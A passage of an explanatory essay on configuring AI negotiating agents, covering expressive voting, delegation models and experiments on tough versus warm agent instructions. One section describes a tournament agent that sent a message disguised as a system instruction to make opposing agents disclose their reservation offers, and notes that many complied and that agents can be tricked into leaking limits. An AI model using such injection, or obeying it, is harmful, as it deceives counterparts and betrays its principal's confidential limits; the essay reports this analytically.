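Suppose electing a hawkish candidate would leave a voter $1,000 worse off, because more talks would break down, but voting for the hawk gives the voter $1 of satisfaction. If the voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, the vote has an expected cost of a tenth of a cent, far less than the $1 of satisfaction. Someone configuring an AI negotiator alone is certain to decide the outcome (*h* = 1), so choosing a hawkish one would cost the full $1,000 for the same $1 of satisfaction. The expected cost equals the satisfaction when the chance of being decisive is one in a thousand.

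If a million voters all reason this way, the hawk wins and each voter loses $1,000. Together they lose a billion dollars and gain satisfaction worth a million dollars, even though none of them made a mistake.

The argument weakens if voters care about each other. The hawk would cost the electorate a billion dollars in total, so a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that is worth $1,000 to the electorate. A voter who values other people's money at one cent on the dollar would value that chance at about $10, more than the $1 of satisfaction. So people will vote expressively only if they are nearly indifferent to their fellow citizens, enjoy the vote a great deal, or don't think about probabilities at all.

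Expressive choice can also make people gentler. Suppose a tough delegate would win a voter $1,000 by forcing a concession, but the voter feels $1 worth of discomfort at supporting a bully.

| | Toughness costs $1,000 but feels good | Toughness gains $1,000 but feels bad |
|---|---|---|
| One of a million voters | Chooses a tough delegate | Chooses a gentle delegate |
| One person configuring an agent | Chooses a gentle delegate | Chooses a tough delegate |

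Choosing alone removes the hawkishness that comes from cheap satisfaction, but it gives strategic calculation its full weight, and calculation may favour toughness too.

Someone whose choice decides the outcome may still choose a tough agent because it feels satisfying, if they stand to lose little money. A tenant disputing a $4 charge might lose 80 cents on average by telling an agent to concede nothing, but value the satisfaction at more than that. In disputes this small, some users will probably make their agents stubborn because they enjoy it.

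### Do people vote this way?

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people vote more expressively when their vote is less likely to matter. Among the laboratory studies reviewed in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016), two clearly support the idea, three support it weakly and four do not support it.

In one of the weakly supportive experiments, by Shayo and Harel, people voted on whether to divide money equally. Even though it went against their own interests, 29% of voters with a 24% chance of being decisive chose the equal division, compared with 40% of those with a 0.01% chance. Kamenica and Egan Brad ran a similar test with 459 people and found that the chance of being decisive made no difference. Most of these experiments set selfishness against generosity, so they provide little evidence about whether voters get satisfaction from voting for hawks.

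Tyran and Wagner also cite an estimate that a vote in the 2008 American presidential election had, on average, a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding it. Laboratory experiments can't easily reproduce such small chances.

In *Partisan bias and expressive voting*, Robbett and Matthews (2018) found that participants who voted on the answers to factual questions gave more partisan answers than those whose own answer decided the outcome. They later wrote in Nieman Lab (2020) that partisans use even anonymous votes to express their affiliation, but that Covid-19 might be an exception. The 2018 study is the closest evidence for the contrast between voters and AI users, but its participants answered questions rather than bargaining with an opponent.

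People sometimes choose tough representatives even when their votes matter. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues divided players into "countries" of three. Six countries each sent a representative to a simulated climate summit. Each representative had €120, and together they had to contribute €360, half of their combined money, over ten rounds. If they fell short, everyone had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept.

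Representatives re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those voted out. One vote in a group of three often decides the outcome, so voters can't easily have made this choice because they thought their votes wouldn't matter. Electing a selfish representative could also benefit a country. By the third game, fair representatives made up for the selfish ones' missing contributions in 10 of 15 groups, and selfish players earned more.

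But the voters may not have been choosing strategically either. Players whose own pledges were selfish gave 71% of their votes to selfish candidates, and players with fair pledges gave 79% of theirs to fair ones. This looks more like choosing someone similar to oneself than strategic voting. If users of AI negotiators do the same, those who decide alone will configure agents that resemble them, without making the agents tougher for strategic reasons.

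### Politicians who have to look tough

An elected delegate usually wants to stay in office. Bandyopadhyay, Chattopadhyay and Oak show in *A model of conflict and leadership* (2022) how this can lead to a hard line that neither the voters nor the leader would otherwise want.

In their model, a leader decides how much land to keep in a dispute with insurgents. Voters gain *y* from keeping *y* units but lose *y*²/(2(1 + *θ*)) from the resulting conflict, where *θ* is the leader's ability on a scale from 0 to 1. More able leaders manage conflict better, so they should keep more land. For a leader with an ability of 0.5, the best amount is 1.5 units.

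Voters see how much land the leader keeps but not how able the leader is, so they re-elect only leaders who keep enough. When leader and voters value land equally and staying in office is worth an extra 0.2 to the leader, the required amount is about 1.69. The leader with an ability of 0.5 keeps 1.69 instead of 1.5 to win re-election, which lowers the voters' net benefit from 0.750 to 0.738.

Less able leaders do more damage by imitating more able ones. A leader with an ability of 0.3 should keep 1.3 units but also raises this to 1.69, which lowers the voters' net benefit from 0.65 to 0.59. If voters could see ability, they would replace anyone below 0.443, but under this standard they re-elect everyone above 0.222. Voters may also be unable to tell an able leader from one who simply likes land, which gives sincere hawks an advantage.

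The distortion disappears if staying in office has no value and the leader shares the voters' preferences. An AI negotiator seems to fit this case, since it has no office to keep, but the company that provides it wants users to come back. A user who can't judge an agent's skill may be impressed by a transcript full of refusals, so the provider could have the same motive as a politician to look tough.

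An audience can affect how representatives act even without an election. In Milinski and colleagues' first game, the experimenters picked representatives at random, and only 33% of groups reached the target, compared with 60% when six people played for themselves. Milinski and colleagues think acting for a watching group may make people more competitive. Language models may respond to an audience too. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies how a user's presence changes an agent's behaviour in negotiation.

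Elections can also restrain leaders. In *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2017), leaders count only a fraction of what a war costs their country. Suppose a country wins 50 units of wealth by attacking a peaceful neighbour and loses 40 to the cost of fighting, for a net gain of 10. A leader who counts only a quarter of the cost sees a gain of 40, so is far more tempted to attack. The threat of losing office offsets this extra temptation.

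Their earlier data on 177 countries since 1816 fit this explanation. Two democracies whose leaders could run again were less likely to fight than other pairs of countries. If at least one leader faced a binding term limit, the pair fought as often as pairs that included an autocracy.

The two models differ in what voters can observe. Voters can easily see and punish a ruinous war, but they can't easily tell whether a concession came from weakness or good judgment. Someone who configures an agent for their own purchase doesn't need an election to restrain the negotiator or a hard line to prove its ability. They bear all of their own side's losses if the talks fail.

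Jennings describes another reason to send a hawk, from work by Cukierman and Tommasi. Voters may trust a conciliatory policy more when a known hawk proposes it, as when Nixon opened relations with China. This reason doesn't apply to a person buying a car, who doesn't have to persuade anyone else that the deal is good.

### One delegate for everyone, or one each

Under majority vote, everyone shares one delegate, usually the one the median voter wants. When each person chooses alone, they each get their own delegate, including people whose views would never win an election.

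Suppose five colleagues each want the same model of car and value it at $10,000. Their preferred limits are $8,500, $9,000, $9,400, $9,700 and $10,000. If they vote on a limit for one shared agent, the median of $9,400 wins. The dealer's agent again splits the difference between the limits.

| Dealer's limit | Shared agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| $8,400 | 5 cars, total gain $5,500 | 5 cars, total gain $5,700 |
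| $9,200 | 5 cars, total gain $3,500 | 3 cars, total gain $1,650 |
| $9,600 | No cars | 2 cars, total gain $550 |

When the dealer's limit is $9,200, the vote gets the two toughest colleagues a car that they would have lost by being too tough. When the limit is $9,600, the vote keeps the two most flexible colleagues from buying a car they would gladly have bought. Separate agents make it less likely that everyone succeeds or fails together.

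Choosing alone also changes who an impasse hurts. When a shared agent fails to make a deal, some of the people who lose it had voted for a softer limit, whereas a buyer with a separate agent loses the car because of a limit they chose themselves. The dealer loses a sale in either case and has no say in the buyer's settings. Other users may also suffer if dealers who keep getting impossible demands stop answering messages from that service.

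People at the extremes matter most when a deal needs everyone's consent, which is also when toughness is most advantageous in Harstad's model. Suppose a developer wants to buy a block of thirty flats and needs every owner to sign. If each owner has a 5% chance of configuring an agent to demand an impossible price, all thirty agree only 21% of the time. If a majority could choose one representative to bind every owner, a few extreme demands would not block the sale, but owners who truly didn't want to leave would have to leave anyway.

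### Can separate users agree to hold back?

An electorate can write rules that restrain its own delegates. In a model by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, if staying in office is worth 0.35 to the leader, voters would do best to promise to re-elect everybody, since no leader would then need to prove their ability. Voters can't keep that promise, because they would rather replace a leader whose policy reveals low ability. The researchers conclude that voters may benefit from making their leaders accept a settlement proposed by a neutral third party.

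However, a rule that binds only one side does not solve the whole problem. In Hamlin and Jennings's example with a fighting cost of 0.1, both groups would prefer two moderate leaders to two extremists. But if the left group passed a law requiring a leader at 0.4, the right group could send an extremist and cut its median member's loss from 0.25 to 0.15. The groups would need a treaty, which elected governments can at least negotiate and impose on citizens who disagree.

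Thousands of separate users have no body that can sign an agreement on restraint for all of them, and each would gain by exempting their own agent from one. Even if all the buyers could agree, they might prefer a shared reputation for toughness, so the agreement has to include the sellers too. A marketplace that both sides use could impose restraint through its terms, but its users would not have voted on the company's rules.

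There is some evidence that users who choose individually don't choose what is best for the group. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played negotiation games with different kinds of AI help. They strongly preferred an adviser, whose suggestions they could ignore, but groups gained the most in total when an AI delegate acted autonomously. People who kept control often changed or rejected the AI's offers in line with cautious social norms, so excessive caution, rather than aggression, reduced the benefit. The result also suggests that people who decide for themselves still care about more than the expected payoff.

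### When a committee writes the settings

Individuals and groups can each delegate to a human or an AI, although the comparison so far has been between voters with a human representative and individuals with an AI negotiator. For example, a person hiring a divorce lawyer chooses alone, while a board approving the settings for a company's AI purchasing agent has to vote.

A small board is still much more like an individual than like an electorate. Suppose its members vote on a tough setting that would cost each of them $1,000, and that voting for it gives a member satisfaction worth $1. If each of the other members is equally likely to vote for or against it, the expected cost of voting for it is as follows.

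| Number of voters | Chance of being decisive | Expected cost of a tough vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $1,000 |
| 5 | 37.5% | $375 |
| 101 | 8% | $80 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.08% | $0.80 |

A voter in a large electorate is most likely to be decisive when each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. If each of the others instead has a 52% chance of voting for the tough setting, a voter among a million has practically no chance of being decisive, while the chance on the five-member board hardly changes. Hamlin and Jennings likewise expect members of small groups to choose instrumentally, meaning for the effect on the outcome.

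A voting rule that looks cautious can make each board member's vote less likely to decide the outcome. If all five members must approve the tough setting, one member's vote decides the outcome only when the other four vote for it. The chance of that is 6.25%, so the expected cost of a tough vote falls from $375 under majority rule to $62.50. *Counting on my vote not counting* reports consistent results from a laboratory experiment on charitable donations. A larger committee or a stricter voting rule raised the share of members who voted for a proposal that would cost all of them money.

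The board example also assumes that its members bear the losses from their mistakes. In a company, shareholders bear most of the loss from an impasse. A purchasing manager who configures an agent may lose little when a supplier walks away, and may hope that a record of refusing price increases will lead to a promotion. The manager then has the career motive to be tough that a politician would have as the delegate.

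The rest of the electoral problem can return when governments or unions set an AI negotiator's limits by vote. If 20,000 union members vote on the lowest wage their negotiator may accept, each has very little influence over the result and can enjoy voting for an unrealistically high figure. If that figure wins, the AI will hold to it, even if most members would have chosen a lower one if deciding alone.

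## Do tough configurations get better deals in practice?

Researchers have begun testing tough settings on language models that negotiate with each other, and the results seem to conflict. In one market, telling agents to bargain hard did not clearly change prices. In a large tournament, unfriendly agents did worse than friendly ones. But in simulated supply contracts, many sellers gained by making their agents more patient than the sellers themselves were. Each experiment tested a different kind of toughness, and the other side could walk away more easily in some than in others.

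### An office market run by agents

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had AI agents trade for 69 of its employees in a classified-ads market. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system, and employees could not approve deals or step in. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

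Anthropic ran three more versions of the market without exchanging any goods, which brought the total to 782 deals. Employees chose their own bargaining style. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude later read the interviews and judged which employees had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Items from aggressive sellers were 5 percentage points more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more per item. Chance could easily explain both differences. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per sale, but they had also asked for about $26 more on average. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could also be due to chance.

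These estimates are too imprecise to show that aggression is useless. They are consistent with aggressive instructions leading buyers to pay anywhere from about $3.30 less per item to about $4.50 more. The average item sold for $20.05, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers about a sixth of the price without Anthropic detecting it.

The adjustment for asking prices is also debatable. If aggressive sellers owned better things, Anthropic was right to make it. But a seller who wants to be tough may start by asking for more, and then the adjustment removes the effect of the tactic that worked. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because employees chose both their style and their prices.

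Still, Katz's argument about hidden contracts implies a weak effect here, because sellers could not read buyers' instructions and most pairs had no long history of trading. The employees were also trading with colleagues, which made the setting unusually friendly.

### Warmth, dominance and lost deals

In February 2025, people from around the world entered a tournament by writing instructions for an AI negotiator. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary round in which the agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, the terms of a job and the terms of a rental, and each agent met every other in both roles. The detailed results below come from the 2025 version of the paper, which counts 180,098 negotiations. According to Liang and Xu, the version published in 2026 counts 182,812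 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and much better negotiators now exist. *PieArena* (2026) gave language models business-school negotiation cases and collected 167 sessions between people at an elite business school. It found that the best models had reached the level of MBA students.

Vaccaro and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.5, to score each entrant's instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth and on dominance, and the same instructions could score high on both. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy for the other side. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests, for instance by opening with an ambitious offer.

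The table shows how much more or less an agent earned, on average, if its score for a trait was 50 points higher. A dash means Vaccaro and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. An agent that failed to reach a deal earned nothing in the price negotiations and 500 points in the other two.

| Negotiation | Average earnings | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
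|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | – | – |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | – | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | – | +28 |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | – | – |

Warm agents tended to accept slightly worse terms but did better overall because they reached more deals. In the rental negotiation, only 63% of attempts succeeded. Judging by the averages, a deal was worth about 2,700 points to each side, compared with 500 for an impasse. An agent that gave up 90 points per deal would therefore break even if its success rate rose from 63% to 66%. An extra 50 points of warmth appears to have raised the success rate by 5 to 15 percentage points.

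Dominance had no significant effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four negotiations, and it increased earnings in the chair negotiation, even counting negotiations that failed. A chair deal was worth about $41 on average, so an agent that gains $4 more per deal earns more overall unless its success rate falls from 68% to below 62%.

The tournament is therefore evidence against making an agent cold, but not against making it firm. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it. But another agent, "Therapist 2.0", built rapport and then used what it learned to get as much as it could. It reached deals, claimed a good share for itself and left a good impression.

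Entrants chose their own style, so those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explain no more than about 1% of the variation in what agents earned across negotiations. The rules also required instructions that would work in any role, so entrants couldn't set a limit for a particular deal. The tournament therefore tested tone and general tactics, but not the effect of a buyer typing "never go above $8,500."

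### Patience as a number

Liang and Xu tested patience, a kind of toughness that is easy to quantify. In their supply-contract negotiations, each agent's instructions include a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of 1,000 is worth 900 if the agents agree in the second round and 810 in the third. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth 400 and then 160. A higher factor therefore makes an agent more patient.

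A simple example shows how much patience can be worth. Suppose a buyer has a factor of 0.9 and a seller has a factor of 0.4, and they take turns proposing how to divide a fixed gain. Let *x* be the share the buyer keeps when proposing, and *y* the share the seller keeps when proposing. A seller who refuses can make the next proposal, but after the delay its share is worth only 0.4*y*, so the buyer doesn't need to offer more than that. By the same reasoning, the seller has to offer the buyer 0.9*x*. This gives two equations:

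*x* = 1 − 0.4*y*

*y* = 1 − 0.9*x*

The solution is *x* = 0.94 and *y* = 0.16. The buyer gets 94% of the gain if it proposes first and 84% if it proposes second.

In the experiment, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Liang and Xu worked out how perfectly strategic players would divide the gain and compared this with the results from nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each negotiating with a copy of itself.

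| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

Patience makes a large difference, but the models stay closer to an even split than the theory predicts. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the variation in shares in their results to the patience settings. That figure depends on how widely they varied the settings, and their range, from 0.4 to 0.9, is very wide.

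### Is it better to exaggerate patience?

Suppose a firm's real discount factor is 0.7, but it tells its agent 0.9. A profit of 1,000 in the third round is then worth 810 by the agent's calculation but only 490 to the firm. Each extra round reduces the deal's value to the firm by 30%, so the agent would have to raise the profit by about 43% to make up for the delay.

Liang and Xu gave one side's agent a factor of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They calculated what the principal would earn at its real factor. The table shows how many of the nine models did best on average with each of the three factors.

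| Principal and real factor | Exaggerated patience | Honest patience | Understated patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, 0.9 | Not tested | 9 | 0 |
| Buyer, 0.9 | Not tested | 4 | 5 |
| Seller, 0.7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Buyer, 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

When the real factor was 0.9, every seller model did best if its principal was honest. But 0.9 was also the most patient setting in the experiment, so these sellers could not exaggerate their patience. When the real factor was 0.7 and sellers could exaggerate, seven of the nine gained from it. The results for sellers therefore fit the advice "choose the toughest setting available" about as well as they fit "tell the truth".

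Buyers have more reason to be cautious about toughness. Five models did better when a buyer with a real factor of 0.9 claimed to be less patient, a softer configuration than the honest one. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, earning 278 more with a factor of 0.7, followed by GPT-5-mini, which earned 234 more. These gains are substantial, since the most a buyer and seller could earn together in this game averages about 1,560.

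Saving time explains some of this. Agents took an average of 3.39 rounds when both had a discount factor of 0.9, and 3.09 when the buyer's was 0.7. But at a real factor of 0.9, finishing that much sooner is worth only about 3%. Either those two models speed up far more than the average, or they also get better terms when they seem less patient. The answer may depend on who makes the first proposal, since a factor of 0.7 was best for buyers of both types when the seller did.

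On average, choosing the best of the three settings for each situation would have earned buyers with a real factor of 0.9 about 75 more than honesty, and sellers 18 more. These averages are somewhat inflated because Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results of 15 negotiations at each one. Some settings probably came out best by luck, like the limits that look good in the taxi company's trials. The settings had a statistically significant effect on earnings, but a firm that copied the best ones should expect to gain less than these averages.

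Each agent also knew the other's discount factor, so an exaggerated factor could work as a commitment. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when patience is hidden. A round of messages between AI agents takes seconds, so a real factor of 0.7 makes sense only if something else slows each round, such as a manager who has to approve every offer.

### When the other side can leave

Aggressive opening offers worked in some of Liang and Xu's other negotiations, which paired leading models from different companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro typically claimed 82% to 92% of the gain in its first offer. It ended up with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, more than either rival model in the same role. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in a deal, so Gemini lost none by demanding so much.

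The difference from the tournament probably comes from what happened after a refusal. Liang and Xu's agents could make a counteroffer but got nothing if they never agreed, so they had little reason to give up. The tournament's instructions reminded agents that they could walk away, and agents negotiating a price could buy or sell elsewhere at a known price. Between a quarter and more than a third of the tournament's negotiations ended without a deal, depending on the type of negotiation.

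In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a similar caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's organisers. Curhan suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if treated coldly. For example, a supplier that sells almost everything to one retailer will probably put up with the retailer's rude agent, but a dealer with a popular car won't put up with a buyer's.

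An aggressive agent can also do well despite many refusals if it has other chances to trade. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in bargaining games with more than two players. The statistical agents earned the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models made more conservative offers and, as a group, earned about as much as the people.

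A car buyer contacting several dealers is in a similar position. Suppose a deal with any one of them would create $2,000 of joint gain, and the buyer's agent can either split it evenly or demand $1,600 of it. Every dealer accepts the even split, but only 30% accept the tougher demand. With one dealer, being tough earns $480 on average, compared with $1,000 for the even split. With five dealers, there is an 83% chance that at least one accepts the tougher demand, so being tough earns about $1,330 on average. An AI negotiator makes this strategy more practical because it can contact four more dealers with almost no extra effort.

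### Whether the agent carries out its instructions

A tough instruction does little if the agent ignores it. In their prompts, Liang and Xu told both agents that they could not accept a contract that lost them money. The weakest group of models, which included GPT-4o-mini, still agreed to such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did. A limit in a prompt is therefore not always the hard limit that the theory of commitment assumes. With a weak model, the principal would need separate software to block deals outside the limit.

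To make their model follow entrants' instructions, the tournament organisers told each agent to behave as though it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the entrant's advice. In pilot tests, agents followed the entrants' strategies more closely with this introduction. The organisers also used a setting that made the model's responses less random. A consumer who adds "be aggressive" to a commercial agent's instructions may see a weaker effect, because the company's own instructions and the model's default tendencies will also shape the agent's behaviour.

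Following a style is easier than bargaining well. In Anthropic's market, an employee called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, and it did so in listing after listing. But when this agent advertised for a bicycle, it started by telling every seller that it had up to $100 to spend, which few human buyers would do. A seller asked for about $75, and they settled on $65.

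Other agents may try to extract that information. "Inject+Voss", one of the tournament's most successful agents at claiming value, sent a message that looked like a system instruction. It told the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that nobody on the other side would see them. Many opponents apparently complied. The tactic put Inject+Voss in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which hurt its overall score.

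Agents that leak their limits give users a new reason to set tough ones. If a buyer tells an agent that they would pay up to $10,000, a dealer can trick the agent into revealing that figure and then ask for nearly that much. If the buyer instead tells the agent to stop at $8,500, the trick reveals only $8,500, and the dealer may believe this is the buyer's real limit because the agent seems to have revealed it by accident. This reason for setting a false limit would disappear if agents reliably kept limits secret.

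### Better models and better instructions

Anthropic also tested whether a stronger model gets better deals. In two versions of the office market, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals each. Across all four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median item cost $12, so these differences are not trivial. One buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

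The stronger model, Opus, got better prices without losing deals, while aggressive instructions had no clear effect on either. Anthropic concluded that model quality mattered much more than instructions. That is probably true for sellers, but the estimate for buyers is so uncertain that aggressive instructions could save them as much as using Opus did ($2.45).

A more capable model does not always get the larger share. Liang and Xu found that the stronger of two OpenAI models did better, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller in negotiations between companies' leading models, keeping only 27% of the gain. The choice of model may therefore make an agent tougher or softer than its user intended.

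Results also depend on who writes the instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same market. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's, even though the agents were built on shared technology.

To find out where this variation came from, the researchers matched each person's agent with different opponents. Some people's agents consistently did better than others', and their creators' personality and gender helped predict the results even though the agents had no information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those seen in negotiations between people, so someone who bargains well in person may not be good at delegating to an agent.

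*Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's actual goals "machine fluency". Anthropic says this work is somewhat in tension with its own finding that aggressive instructions made little difference. The two are compatible if skill matters more than aggression. A skilled user might tell the model which terms to give up first and when to leave, whereas "Bargain hard" leaves almost everything to the model.

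The tournament's overall winner, "NegoMate", is a good example of such skill. Its creator told it to reason step by step before negotiating, which included ranking its own goals, estimating the other side's and deciding when to walk away. It hid this reasoning from its opponents. Vaccaro and colleagues report that it earned the most points in the two negotiations with several issues and that its opponents rated it second-highest of all the agents. Its plan included being firm, but this firmness came from analyzing each deal and did not require hostility.

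Users may not notice when their instructions or their model are poor. Of the 28 people in Anthropic's market who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could explain. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Someone who sells one snowboard, unlike the taxi company with its many similar cars, has nothing to compare the price with and could keep using a bad configuration for years.

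### When both sides choose their settings

These experiments mainly measure what one side gains against opponents whose settings stay fixed. They do not test what happens when both principals keep adjusting until neither wants to change, which is when Kolumbus and Nisan predict that two firms can both end up worse off. An agent's success can also depend heavily on its opponent. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max took 91% of the gain against a copy of itself, but only 61% against Gemini 3 Pro.

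The tournament's figures give a rough estimate of how much one agent's coldness hurts the other side. In the rental negotiation, an agent that was 50 points colder earned about 226 points less, while the two sides together earned about 522 less, so the other side lost nearly 300. A principal who looks only at its own results therefore sees less than half of the combined loss. If the effects simply add up, two agents that were both 50 points colder would each earn about 520 points less, more than a quarter of the average.

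Firmness has a different effect in the chair negotiation, because a change in price only moves money from one side to the other. If dominance gains one side $4 on a completed deal, the other side loses $4. When both principals choose more dominant agents, these gains should roughly cancel out, and both principals could lose if their agents then reach fewer deals. A principal may still want the more dominant agent, since having the softer one would be worse.

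The tournament also offers some evidence of how people adjust their settings. After the preliminary round, entrants learned how their agents had performed compared with others and could rewrite the instructions. The 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average. They did this even though warm agents had earned more in the preliminary round and the scoring rewarded making a good impression on the other side. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may be the reason. According to Walsh, many entrants had assumed from the start that a ruthless agent would do best.

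Choosing more dominance was reasonable for the chair negotiation, where it raised earnings, but reducing warmth was probably a mistake. An entrant who studied completed deals would have seen that warm agents got worse terms, but might have overlooked the deals that colder agents lost. The final also included new kinds of negotiation, so some entrants may have changed their instructions for other reasons. Entrants had only one chance to revise, between the two rounds, and we don't know whether they would have kept making their agents colder or made them warmer again after seeing how many negotiations failed.

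## Would making configurations visible and binding reduce aggression?

Making configurations visible and binding should, on its own, make tough settings more attractive. If a buyer's AI negotiator could prove to a car dealer that its limit is $8,500 and that nobody can change it before tomorrow, the dealer would have no reason to hold out for more. The buyer would then have the kind of commitment that Schelling described, which most users of negotiating apps lack.

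Suppose each side in the car sale can choose only an honest limit or the tough one used earlier, $8,500 for the buyer and $9,500 for the seller. If both choose honest limits, each gains $1,000. If only one chooses a tough limit, that side gains $1,750 and the other gains $250. If both choose tough limits, there is no sale. A buyer who proves a limit of $8,500 before the seller has chosen therefore gains $750 more than in an honest sale. The seller has the same opportunity, so each wants to lock in first. If checking a proof takes a minute, both may lock in tough limits during that minute and lose the sale. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

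But once each side can read the other's setting, it can also make its own setting depend on what the other has chosen. Either side can then offer to show restraint if the other does too.

### Agents that respond to each other

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, showed how much this could achieve in theory. If everyone knows the contracts between principals and their delegates, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium of the delegation game. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out don't count here.)

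In the market where two firms choose how much to produce, if both can misstate their costs in full view of each other, each produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50. Polo and Tedeschi report the same result in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* for managers whose pay depends only on their own firm's revenue and costs. But if a manager's pay can also depend on the rival's profit, the firms can reach any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone.

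Suppose each firm visibly sets its agent to match the other's output. A firm that produces *q* then knows that its rival will produce *q* too, so its profit is *q*(1/2 − 2*q*). This is highest at *q* = 1/8, where each firm earns 1/32, more than the 1/36 each earns when both are honest. But less aggression between principals can hurt others. Here, the price customers pay rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Similarly, according to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, retailers who promise to match any competitor's price can end up charging what a monopolist would.

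Rules like these can also be circular. If both agents only match each other, any quantity is consistent with their instructions. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two retailers each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, but no pair of prices satisfies both promises.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoided the circularity by letting each program respond to the other program's text rather than its final action. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two programmers each decide whether to make some private disk space available for public use. Both are better off if both share than if neither does, but each prefers to keep their own space whatever the other does. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give payoffs that fit this dilemma: 3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if neither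 does, and 4 for a lone defector whose partner gets 1.

Each programmer submits a program to a computer, which lets the programs read each other. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. The table shows what the first programmer gets.

| First programmer's program | Second uses the copy program | Second always cooperates | Second always defects |
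|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with a copy | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Always defects | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If the second programmer uses the copy program, the first gets 3 by using it too. The copy program defects against any other program, so the first would get at most 2 by using something else. Neither programmer gains by switching, and both cooperate even though they play only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs.

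He also proved, more generally, that program equilibria in any game can produce every combination of payoffs that the players' strategies make possible, as long as each player gets at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the most they can get when everyone else is trying to keep their payoff low. With the two limits in the car sale, each side's threat point is $250. Readable programs therefore make a fair deal possible without favouring it over an unfair one. One program equilibrium gives both principals $1,000, but another gives the buyer $1,750 and the seller $250.

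Restraint is also harder to protect in a car sale than in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the buyer's program sets an honest limit for an identical program and a tough limit for any other. A seller who reads this before choosing should submit the same program and gain $1,000. But if the seller has already locked in $9,500, the buyer must give up a $250 gain to punish the seller, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma defecting is already the best response to a defector. The seller therefore has a reason to commit first and hope that the buyer's program is not yet final.

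### Different programs and false ones

The copy program defects even when the difference between the two programs is harmless. If one programmer adds a blank line, both programs defect and each person gets 2. Two companies are unlikely to give their negotiators identical instructions, since they sell different things and have different limits. With language models, even identical prompts may not be enough, because different models can act on the same words differently.

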